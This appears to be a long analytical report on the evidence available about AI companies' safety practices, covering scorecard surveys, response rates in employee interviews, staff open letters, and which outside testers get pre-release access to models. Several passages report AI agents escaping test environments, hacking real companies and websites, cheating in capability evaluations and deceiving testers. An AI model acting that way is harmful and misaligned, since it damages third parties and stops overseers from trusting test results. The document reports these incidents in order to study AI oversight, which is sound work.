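Even for the nine companies in both editions, the average does not show how much individual scores rose or fell. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than ten. The median change was a loss of six points.

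These companies also faced different questions in 2025. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones, and wrote 55 from scratch. They made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Other changes made points easier to earn. For data, the researchers now ask only about the five largest sources of each type, and for some facts a company doesn't have, it can earn the point by naming the supplier that does. Without the same companies' scores on the old questions, it is impossible to say how much of the 6.1 points comes from the new ones.

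Some companies did become less open, however. Wan and colleagues could compare answers directly where the question stayed the same. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither disclosed the equivalent fact in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. These examples are better evidence of declining openness than the drop in the average, because they cannot be explained by new questions or a different set of companies.

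### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a broader scope than the Stanford researchers' work. It grades companies on how responsibly they behave, including how open they are. The 2026 edition covers six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in each area. The overall score is the average of the six grades.

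The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, so a company can't leave the ranking by refusing to cooperate. This avoids the main weakness of the 2024 Stanford edition. But the panel knows much more about some companies than others, partly because of a survey the institute sends them. Of the 34 questions in the winter 2025 survey, 16 were about whistleblower policies. The others covered outside testing, internal use of models before release, and safety practices and teams.

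The Future of Life Institute's record for summer 2025 shows three answers from seven companies. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute received five from eight, and in summer 2026 five from nine:

| Edition | Answered the survey | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta |
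| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. In winter 2025, they averaged 1.87 and the other three companies averaged 1.03. The gap was wider in 2026, when the averages were 1.83 and 0.58. If answering were unrelated to the score, five respondents would take the top five of nine places only once in 126 times.

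Not every respondent scored much higher than the non-respondents. In winter 2025, Z.ai was the lowest-scoring respondent with 1.12, and Meta was the highest-scoring non-respondent with 1.10. In 2026, only 0.01 points separated Z.ai from Alibaba, which had not answered. The large difference in average scores between the two groups comes mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored at least 2.0 both times.

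Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the ranking in summer 2025, when OpenAI was the only one of the three that had answered the survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked about the same after they began answering. Answering seems to make little difference for companies that already publish a lot.

### What a missing answer does to a grade

Answering the survey can raise a company's score even if its safety practices stay the same. Part of the effect is direct, because completing the survey is one of ten indicators in the information sharing area. The institute sets no fixed weights, but if reviewers weighted the indicators in an area equally, going from an F to an A on this one, a difference of 4.0, would raise the information sharing grade by 0.4. That area is one of six, so the overall score would rise by about 0.07.

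The direct effect of 0.07 points is about a twentieth of the 1.25-point gap between the two groups in 2026, so it can't explain much of that gap. But it is several times the margin between Z.ai and Alibaba. If Alibaba had submitted a completed survey, it might well have finished above Z.ai, and the scores might not have divided so neatly between respondents and non-respondents.

Survey answers also give reviewers evidence, which probably matters more. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have either described theirs in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. A company with an equally good policy that it neither published nor described would get no credit for it.

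Disclosure can count against a company. In its 2026 survey response, OpenAI said it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. For xAI and Mistral, the institute recorded "No information found" on the same subject. A reviewer could reasonably mark down OpenAI for admitting it has no requirement, or xAI and Mistral for giving no answer. If reviewers punish the admission more, companies with awkward answers have a reason to skip the survey.

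Reviewers treat missing evidence differently. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate," while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. A lack of reported scandals could mean that staff are content, or that nobody outside would hear about it if they weren't. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

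The institute notes that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects them to follow regulations and official standards instead. Since winter 2025, the institute has given reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. This should make reviewers less likely to mistake the effects of a different legal system for indifference to safety, but the summary does not show what a particular company does.

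xAI answered both surveys in 2025 and skipped the one in 2026, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The score might have fallen about as much if xAI had answered. DeepSeek, which answered in neither edition, fell slightly further, from 1.02 to 0.47, and Z.ai kept answering but still dropped from 1.12 to 0.88. Between editions, the review panel also lost two members and gained one, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

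Meta's case is better evidence that answering helps. Meta answered in 2026 after missing both surveys in 2025, and it was the only one of the eight returning companies whose score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32. Its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, as one would expect if the answers mattered. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, its set of rules for handling dangerous models, and its grade in that area rose too. Answering the survey may have caused some of the improvement, or a change of attitude inside the company may have led it both to publish the framework and to answer.

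Who is asking may also affect which companies reply. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and in October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The indicators include endorsing that statement and signing the Code of Practice, the European Union's voluntary code for complying with its AI Act. A company that disagrees with the institute's aims has less reason to spend staff time on its survey, and loses marks for the disagreement as well as for the missing answers. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive has signed the statement, and Z.ai answered all three surveys. OpenAI also answered all three, although its leaders had not signed, so a company does not have to agree with the institute to take part.

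### Whether a scorecard should penalise silence

Mistral, which came last in 2026, has objected that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. The objection has some basis. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer has little control over once people have their own copy. In winter 2025 the institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. A company that believes open release makes AI safer would think the index is treating disputed opinions as good practice.

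Openness explains only part of Mistral's result. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, but it had not published one by the 2026 edition. It could publish a framework, describe a whistleblower policy or fill in a survey without closing any of its models. Open models tend to do well in the Stanford index. In 2025, developers with open flagship models averaged 50 and the others averaged 35, while Mistral scored 18 with a closed model.

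The economics of disclosure gives a reason to penalise silence. If companies can skip a survey without penalty, those with the worst answers gain the most by skipping it. Unravelling would remove that advantage only if readers were suspicious enough of silence, and the laboratory game run by Jin and colleagues suggests that many are not. A scorecard can partly compensate by marking silent companies down. The public also wants these companies to be open, so a company that refuses to say how it protects whistleblowers falls short on openness even if its policy is excellent.

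Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. In winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed completing the survey among the improvements made by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to complete it too. Meta did so in the next edition, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The companies that respond to this pressure may be the ones that care most about their reputation in the West. If so, penalties will bring in more evidence about companies that outsiders already know fairly well than about those they know least.

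When a scorecard penalizes silence, a single grade measures both how carefully a company works and how willing it is to answer. This makes the grade less useful to buyers and regulators who want to know how carefully the company works. An investor who compares xAI's grades for 2025 and 2026 can't tell how much of the fall reflects its safety practices. The grade is also a poor basis for estimating what non-respondents are like, because their silence has already lowered it.

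The institute could have reviewers grade every company on public evidence first, and then again after reading the survey answers. If it published both grades, the difference would show how much the answers affected a company's result, and the first grade would be a fairer way to compare companies that answered with those that didn't. Reviewers would have more work, and companies that publish a lot would still have an advantage, but readers could decide for themselves how much to hold a company's silence against it.

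## Surveys and interviews of people who work at AI companies

A company that fills in a questionnaire gives its official answer, while its employees can describe what happens in practice, such as whether a team runs the tests that company policy requires. Researchers can also approach employees individually, so they can still gather evidence about a company that refuses to take part. But most invited employees do not participate, and those who do have reasons to hold back.

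### Where interviewees drop out

*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) describes the obstacles to recruiting participants for three studies with a total of 86 tech workers. Appeals on Twitter and on Blind, an anonymous forum for tech employees, failed, and the Blind posts mostly drew suspicion. Introductions from insiders worked best, but recruiting for a single study still took about a year. Research scientists are easier to find than engineers because they are more publicly visible, and contractors often can't reveal which company they work for.

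*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) gives an idea of how much it helps to recruit through contacts inside a company. The researchers contacted 18 people from online communities who had answered an earlier survey, and one replied. Emails and referrals within Microsoft brought in 13 participants. The researchers then excluded the person recruited online and limited the study to Microsoft.

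Researchers who want to study employees through their company usually need the company's permission. For *What Should I Do?*, a study of how programmers should use AI, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) worked with Microsoft and approached five other companies. Only Pfizer agreed, and some organisations did not want to discuss their practices publicly, even though the subject is not very sensitive. Needing permission also lets the company influence what researchers study. Scheuerman once planned a study with an industry team on how content moderators react to the material they review, but the company refused because the findings might expose it to legal claims.

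Employees who don't need permission may still worry about their confidentiality agreements. Some of Scheuerman's recruits agreed to talk but backed out when a new controversy hit their company, which is when outsiders could learn the most from them. Even after leaving her company over ethical concerns, one woman had never talked about her time there, and she told Scheuerman, "The NDA is really the fear." In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also complained about broad confidentiality agreements, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

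Employees have little to gain from taking these risks. Well-paid staff don't need the gift cards researchers offer, some companies forbid them to accept one, and talking to academics rarely counts towards a promotion. Scheuerman concludes that those who take part mostly do so because they believe in sharing knowledge. They may well be more open about their work than the colleagues who declined.

Employees who do agree to be interviewed may want themselves or their employer to look competent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds a financial motive. People are more inclined to be dishonest as a group when the whole group stands to gain, as it could from a model release or a rise in the company's value. An engineer who owns shares and admits that a test was skipped could cost every colleague money.

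Finally, interviewees may get to check their quotes before publication. This probably makes them more candid, since they know they can withdraw a quote later. But readers can't see what an interviewee withdrew, just as they can't see what a company redacted from an evaluator's report.

Scheuerman suggested that companies list employees who are willing to talk to researchers, explain what confidentiality agreements actually forbid, and reward participation. Scheuerman acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a list are also a selected group, and that a company could use the list to promote the views it likes. The 2025 paper on compliance reviews recommends private interviews with credible anonymity and stronger whistleblower protections. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe the wider problem that the industry controls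 the data researchers would need to decide whether to regulate it. Studies from 2026 still report much the same difficulties that Scheuerman did.

### A survey with a high response rate

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Of these, 51 replied (55 percent), a high response rate for a survey of AI experts. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

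The paper does not break down the 92 people by employer, so the exact response rate among company staff is unknown. Anywhere from none to all of the 41 people who didn't reply could have been company staff, which puts the rate between 38 and 100 percent.

Company respondents may have been more cautious than the others. *New Survey*, a summary of the survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Twelve of them, about half of the company respondents, give one of the developers as their employer. Among everyone else, 21 of 26 agreed to be named. (The comparison is approximate, because respondents chose their own category and a few names on the list have no employer beside them.) Eleven of the 12 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Readers can't check whether the other 13 company respondents came from a better mix of companies.

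Company staff agreed with the statements more than the other respondents did, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people at nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues took this to mean that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. But the researchers had chosen experts with a record in safety and governance, so the company respondents were probably more like members of the safety team than the average engineer. They may also have been those in that group who most wanted to be heard.

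Average answers also differed by type of employer. Company staff averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, compared with 1.0 for nonprofit staff and 1.5 for academics. On pausing development if dangerous abilities appear, company staff averaged 1.4 and the others 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 people in one group and 13 in each of the others, the survey could easily have missed real differences. Company staff were the group most in favour of giving independent researchers access to models.

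### Interview studies from 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented recent interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Participants came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among other places. The paper also defines xAI as a frontier company but does not name it among the participants' employers.

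Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If half of the 157 people who were invited but not interviewed held the same view, the share among everyone invited would be 54 percent instead of 80. Field and colleagues do not claim to measure a consensus, and they tried to find dissenters by asking interviewees to recommend people who might disagree with them. But they found many of their candidates by searching for papers and workshops on the subject, and researchers who don't take the idea seriously have little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

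All the participants from frontier developers said that their colleagues regularly discuss the subject, while academics were more sceptical about it. Interviewees said that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies, a selection effect that could explain part of the difference. They also reported that company leaders encourage such discussions. That could be true at every company, but employees whose bosses discourage these discussions would have been less likely to agree to an interview. Field and colleagues replaced each employer's name with a general label, so readers can't tell whether the seven current employees work at several companies or mostly at one.

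A response rate of 14 percent isn't unusual. At Microsoft, Choudhuri and colleagues got replies from 15 percent of 8,000 developers in 2025 and 8 percent of another 4,000 a year later, even though the research team included Microsoft employees. After they removed empty and implausibly fast replies, the second survey had 217 usable responses, about 5 percent of those invited. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 6 percent response rate among 9,407 AI researchers who received an email invitation. Much non-response is therefore probably due to busyness or indifference rather than fear.

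People who decline once may accept later. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports on interviews to which researchers invited the same AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Of the 27 who took part in 2023, 14 had not taken part in 2021. That fits Groves and Couper's view that each person has some chance of answering any given request.

Two other studies from 2026 don't report how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves harmfully. They recruited through their own networks and social media, and say the sample was small partly because it was difficult to get industry staff to take part. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics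 about studies with human participants, and interviewed 17, only one of whom worked in industry. They acknowledge that industry researchers were under-represented relative to their influence.

| Study | Invited | Took part | Where participants worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, survey | 92 | 51 (55%) | 25 at AI developers |
| Field and colleagues, interviews | 182 | 25 (14%) | 7 at frontier developers, 4 formerly |
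| Choudhuri and colleagues, first survey | 8,000 | 1,193 (15%) | Microsoft |
| Choudhuri and colleagues, second survey | 4,000 | 332 (8%) | Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub |
| Choudhuri and colleagues, second survey at Pfizer | not given | 74 | Pfizer |
| Li and colleagues, interviews | not given | 5 | 4 in industry, companies not named |
| Bo and colleagues, survey | not given | 93 | 71% in academia |
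| Bo and colleagues, interviews | not given | 17 | 1 in industry |

The survey has no response rate for Pfizer because an engineering leader there passed it on to staff, and the researchers don't know how many people received it. Among the 2025 and 2026 studies in the table, only the one by Field and colleagues both has a known number of invitees and includes current staff from frontier developers. It includes seven such staff.

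A study needs only a few lines to report how many potential participants it lost, as *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) shows. The researchers, who studied programmers building on other companies' models, identified 868 possible participants and scheduled 17 interviews. Thirteen people turned up, and two of those gave no useful answers.

### What a few interviews can establish

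One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed defended small samples, saying that with careful questions "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". This is right for some research questions. One credible person who has seen a practice is enough to show that it exists, and an interview can also reveal how the practice works and why people follow it.

In five interviews by Li and colleagues, the participants in industry said that they don't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They use internal tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and records of how people use the product. One interviewee said that the team behind a published benchmark had little reason to keep it up to date because they never learned whether anyone was using it. Four of the five admitted that they had not updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. This admission is fairly believable,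 because people who want to look competent don't usually invent that sort of thing. The interviews don't show what share of companies ignore published benchmarks.

Researchers can more easily establish that a practice exists than how common it is. For example, if one employee in five has seen a practice and researchers interview five employees at random, there is a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that none of them has seen it. With 25 interviews, the chance is under 1 percent.

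Now suppose that employees who have seen the practice are half as likely to accept an interview. They then make up only 11 percent of those who accept, so any estimate of how common the practice is will be too low by almost half. But 25 interviews would still have only about a 5 percent chance of missing the practice entirely, compared with 55 percent for five interviews. A sample of 25 can therefore be enough to discover that a practice exists, even with considerable selection, but no number of interviews will help if a confidentiality agreement keeps everyone who knows about it from talking.

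Interviewers often stop when new conversations bring up few new themes, a point called saturation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* aimed for saturation in its 57 interviews. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop, but it applies only to the kind of people who agree to talk. If the people who refuse share an experience that the others lack, the interviews can reach saturation without anyone mentioning that experience.

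### Open letters as evidence of staff opinion

Unlike a survey, an open letter records only the people who agree with it. On July 28, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

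These totals have no denominator. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an attempt by Andrew Trask to supply one, using staff numbers from LinkedIn on the day of publication:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough. LinkedIn data is self-reported, and the last figure is far too small to cover all of Google's staff, although some signatories list Google as their employer. The staff numbers also include people in jobs such as sales, who may never have seen the letter.

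If the signatures are genuine and sincere, at least 546 people at Anthropic supported the statement on the first day. The other 90 percent of staff may have disagreed, agreed in private, or not heard about it, so support could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. The signatures therefore don't show that 90 percent of Anthropic's staff opposed the statement, or that AI company employees in general supported it.

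The gap in signing rates between Anthropic and OpenAI could come entirely from differences in how the letter circulated or how comfortable people felt about signing, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. If 60 percent of staff at each company agreed with the statement, for example, then about 16 percent of those supporters signed at Anthropic and about 6 percent at OpenAI.

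Fear of their employer normally discourages people from signing, but at Anthropic and OpenAI the pressure was probably to sign this letter. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said publicly that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Employees at either company could sign without much risk and might even have hoped to please their bosses. This pressure can't have been overwhelming, given how many people didn't sign. thezvi noticed that xAI was the only conspicuous absence from the list. Its staff may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid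 to sign, or never been shown it.

Peer pressure also raises the count. Signatories' names are public, so employees can see which colleagues and managers have signed before deciding whether to sign. The 1,324 signatures are therefore not independent judgements. The letter's early supporters seem to have made a particular effort to recruit senior people, and thezvi estimates that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed.

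The number of signatures can't show how many employees want a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request as one for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, which people can support for very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down. Another OpenAI employee was proud to sign but was "not in favor of stopping." According to thezvi, the request was deliberately vague, and this helped to attract signatures.

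An employee's signature on an open letter is better evidence of conviction when the letter opposes the employer than when the chief executive has also signed it. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a different letter calling for limits on military uses of AI, while their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the US government that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes the letter's argument that the government's pressure works only "if none of us know where the others stand." The signers were opposing a deal that their own companies seemed to want, so some who agreed with them probably kept quiet, and the count is likely to understate support.

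## Testing by outside evaluators and the models they are not given

Outside testers can run a model themselves instead of relying on what the company or its staff say about it. But developers mostly decide which testers get a model before release and on what terms, and in 2026 the US government began to influence those decisions.

### How a model reaches a tester

Most testing before release is voluntary, so developers choose whom to invite. Government testers include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body founded in 2023, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private testers include METR, Apollo Research, which looks for signs of deception, and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. Because testers specialise, the choice of tester also determines which dangers get independent scrutiny.

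The developer then chooses which version to hand over. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it did not release, and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Testing an early version gives evaluators time to influence the product, but their results may not apply to the version the company sells. For example, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived too often. Anthropic later released a different version, so Apollo's finding was about a model the public never used.

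Whether a model's safeguards are on during testing matters as much as which version is tested. Evaluators can measure what a model is able to do by testing it with the safeguards off. If they are on, the test measures what an ordinary user could get from the model. A company that supplies the model only with safeguards on will probably get a more reassuring report, even if the evaluator does everything right.

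Time and computing power limit what a tester can find. AISI reports that an AI agent's measured ability changes when the cap on its computing is raised. More runs also make rare behaviour easier to catch. In AISI's cyber tests in the summer of 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. If every run carried that same risk, a tester would have a 43 percent chance of seeing no unauthorised actions in ten runs, and an 8 percent chance in 30. METR said in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, so a longer test might have found more.

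Testers also need detailed records of what the model did, because a tester that sees only the final score could mistake cheating for skill. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Finally, a contract may give the company some control over what the tester publishes. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in 2025, and saw sensitive information from OpenAI. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, a condition that METR said did not apply to its other reports at the time. If a company can block reports, only those it is willing to accept get published. A company without a veto can still decline to invite the tester again.

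The public rarely learns how many tests produced no report. In the two years to late 2025, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, but the titles and summaries of its blog posts up to then name only five models. Some of the others appear inside the posts or in combined results. Outsiders can't tell how many of its evaluations went entirely unpublished, or whether the reason was a company's decision, the institute's own decision or a security concern.

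### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, on September 1, 2026. Fable is on general sale and refuses certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos refuses less, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

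About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called it the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it more narrowly as a first for Anthropic's models. The narrower claim is safer because no public evidence shows that every other large developer had always submitted its models.

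British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The government did not criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If Brundage is right, American testing would not fully replace the British tests.

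AISI also had a particular reason to want access to Mythos 5.1. In August, it had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them by the model's predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic then ran its own simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. AISI, which had seen the problem first-hand, could not check this improvement before release.

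METR, an outside evaluator, examined Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says the findings matched its own judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low. For hacking ability, the summary of the model report relies on Anthropic's internal tests.

Anthropic has said little about the decision. In its launch announcement, it wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, but it did not explain why AISI lacked access. Ruberry reported that, in the week of the Financial Times story, Anthropic also promised to give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. That description fits METR, which had investigated one such incident in August.

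The US government may have prompted the decision. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, added that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would also not get three models launched on September 22: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

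Whether this request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1 is still unconfirmed. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict access. But the model came out on September 1, so either the order came almost immediately afterward or the request began earlier than that account suggests.

The US government had intervened before. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of a new model in June at the Trump administration's request. The government also temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But AISI tested Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use it, and it tested GPT-6 Astra within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch. The US government may have finished reviewing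 Astra first, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official claimed.

Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. After the incidents in AISI's tests, the company paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security. Nobody has publicly linked that pause to Mythos 5.1, but its timing fits about as well as that of the White House request.

An outsider should draw different conclusions from these two explanations. If Washington asked every American company to hold back every new model, the gap in AISI's evidence has little to do with how Mythos 5.1 behaves. But if Anthropic held the model back because the previous one had behaved badly in the same tests, the gap is directly related to what AISI was trying to measure. The effect on the evidence would be the same whether Anthropic reasonably feared another accident or wanted to avoid bad publicity.

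The Trump administration had withdrawn its request by October 11, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report. Neither company nor the president's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. Butcher says the Telegraph credited the withdrawal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

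AISI does seem to have received a later Anthropic model. The contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show that the model report for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, has a section on testing by AISI. The section is in the chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), not the chapter on cyber abilities. It is therefore good evidence that cooperation resumed, but weaker evidence that AISI could again test everything it had tested before.

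### What AISI published about OpenAI's models

On December 1, AISI published its own report on the hacking ability of three OpenAI models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way to break in. Both Astra models succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

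AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use them to break into a real company.

Ordinary customers can't switch the safeguards off, so nobody could have produced this result with only the public version. The result was also useful outside the AI industry. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

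The report covers no Anthropic model, although Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its strongest yet at cyber tasks. Someone who reads only this report might conclude that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous, when they are simply the ones that were tested. OpenAI also had less to fear from the result than it might seem, because proof that a model is exceptionally capable can attract customers as well as alarm governments. A finding that a model ignores instructions has no such commercial benefit, so companies have more reason to resist tests of behaviour than tests of ability.

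Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is another outside report that is both alarming and flattering. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the highest category.

### Who tests whom

Some developers appear again and again in the public record of outside testing in 2025 and 2026:

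| Tester | Developers whose models it examined | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot | invitation for American models, public weights for most Chinese ones |
| CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot | much the same |
| METR | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | much the same |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | invitation |
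| Irregular | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | invitation |

Google's place in the first row depends on its own statement, made when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, that AISI had received early access and Apollo had made an independent assessment. AISI's list of posts mentions Google DeepMind and Microsoft only as research partners. Meta is not on that list, but it took part in METR's study of AI agents inside companies, and ITPro has linked Irregular to testing incidents that involved Meta's models. Without those incidents, outsiders might not have known about that testing.

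xAI and Mistral appear nowhere in the table. This doesn't prove that nobody outside the companies has tested their models, since testers do not always publish and the US government has kept the details of its voluntary scheme private. It does mean that the public has far less independent evidence about them than about OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies that don't answer scorecard questions usually have weak answers, so their silence makes the industry look better. Outside testing can also make the companies that cooperate look worse than those that don't. All 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's August report came from Anthropic and OpenAI models, because those were the models tested. A ranking by number of known incidents would put xAI ahead of both companies, but it would mostly reflect which companies had given testers access.

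Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions in the report and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but this comparison is fair only if AISI tested the two models equally often and in the same way. The researchers said the actions came from "a few connected behaviors", so Mythos 5's 17 actions were not all separate failures.

These incidents have made testing more difficult. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off their safeguards, and some then acted against real people and organisations. In a test by Irregular, an OpenAI model was given internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies and their testers had not fully agreed on procedures. AISI has since tightened its network controls and added live monitoring.

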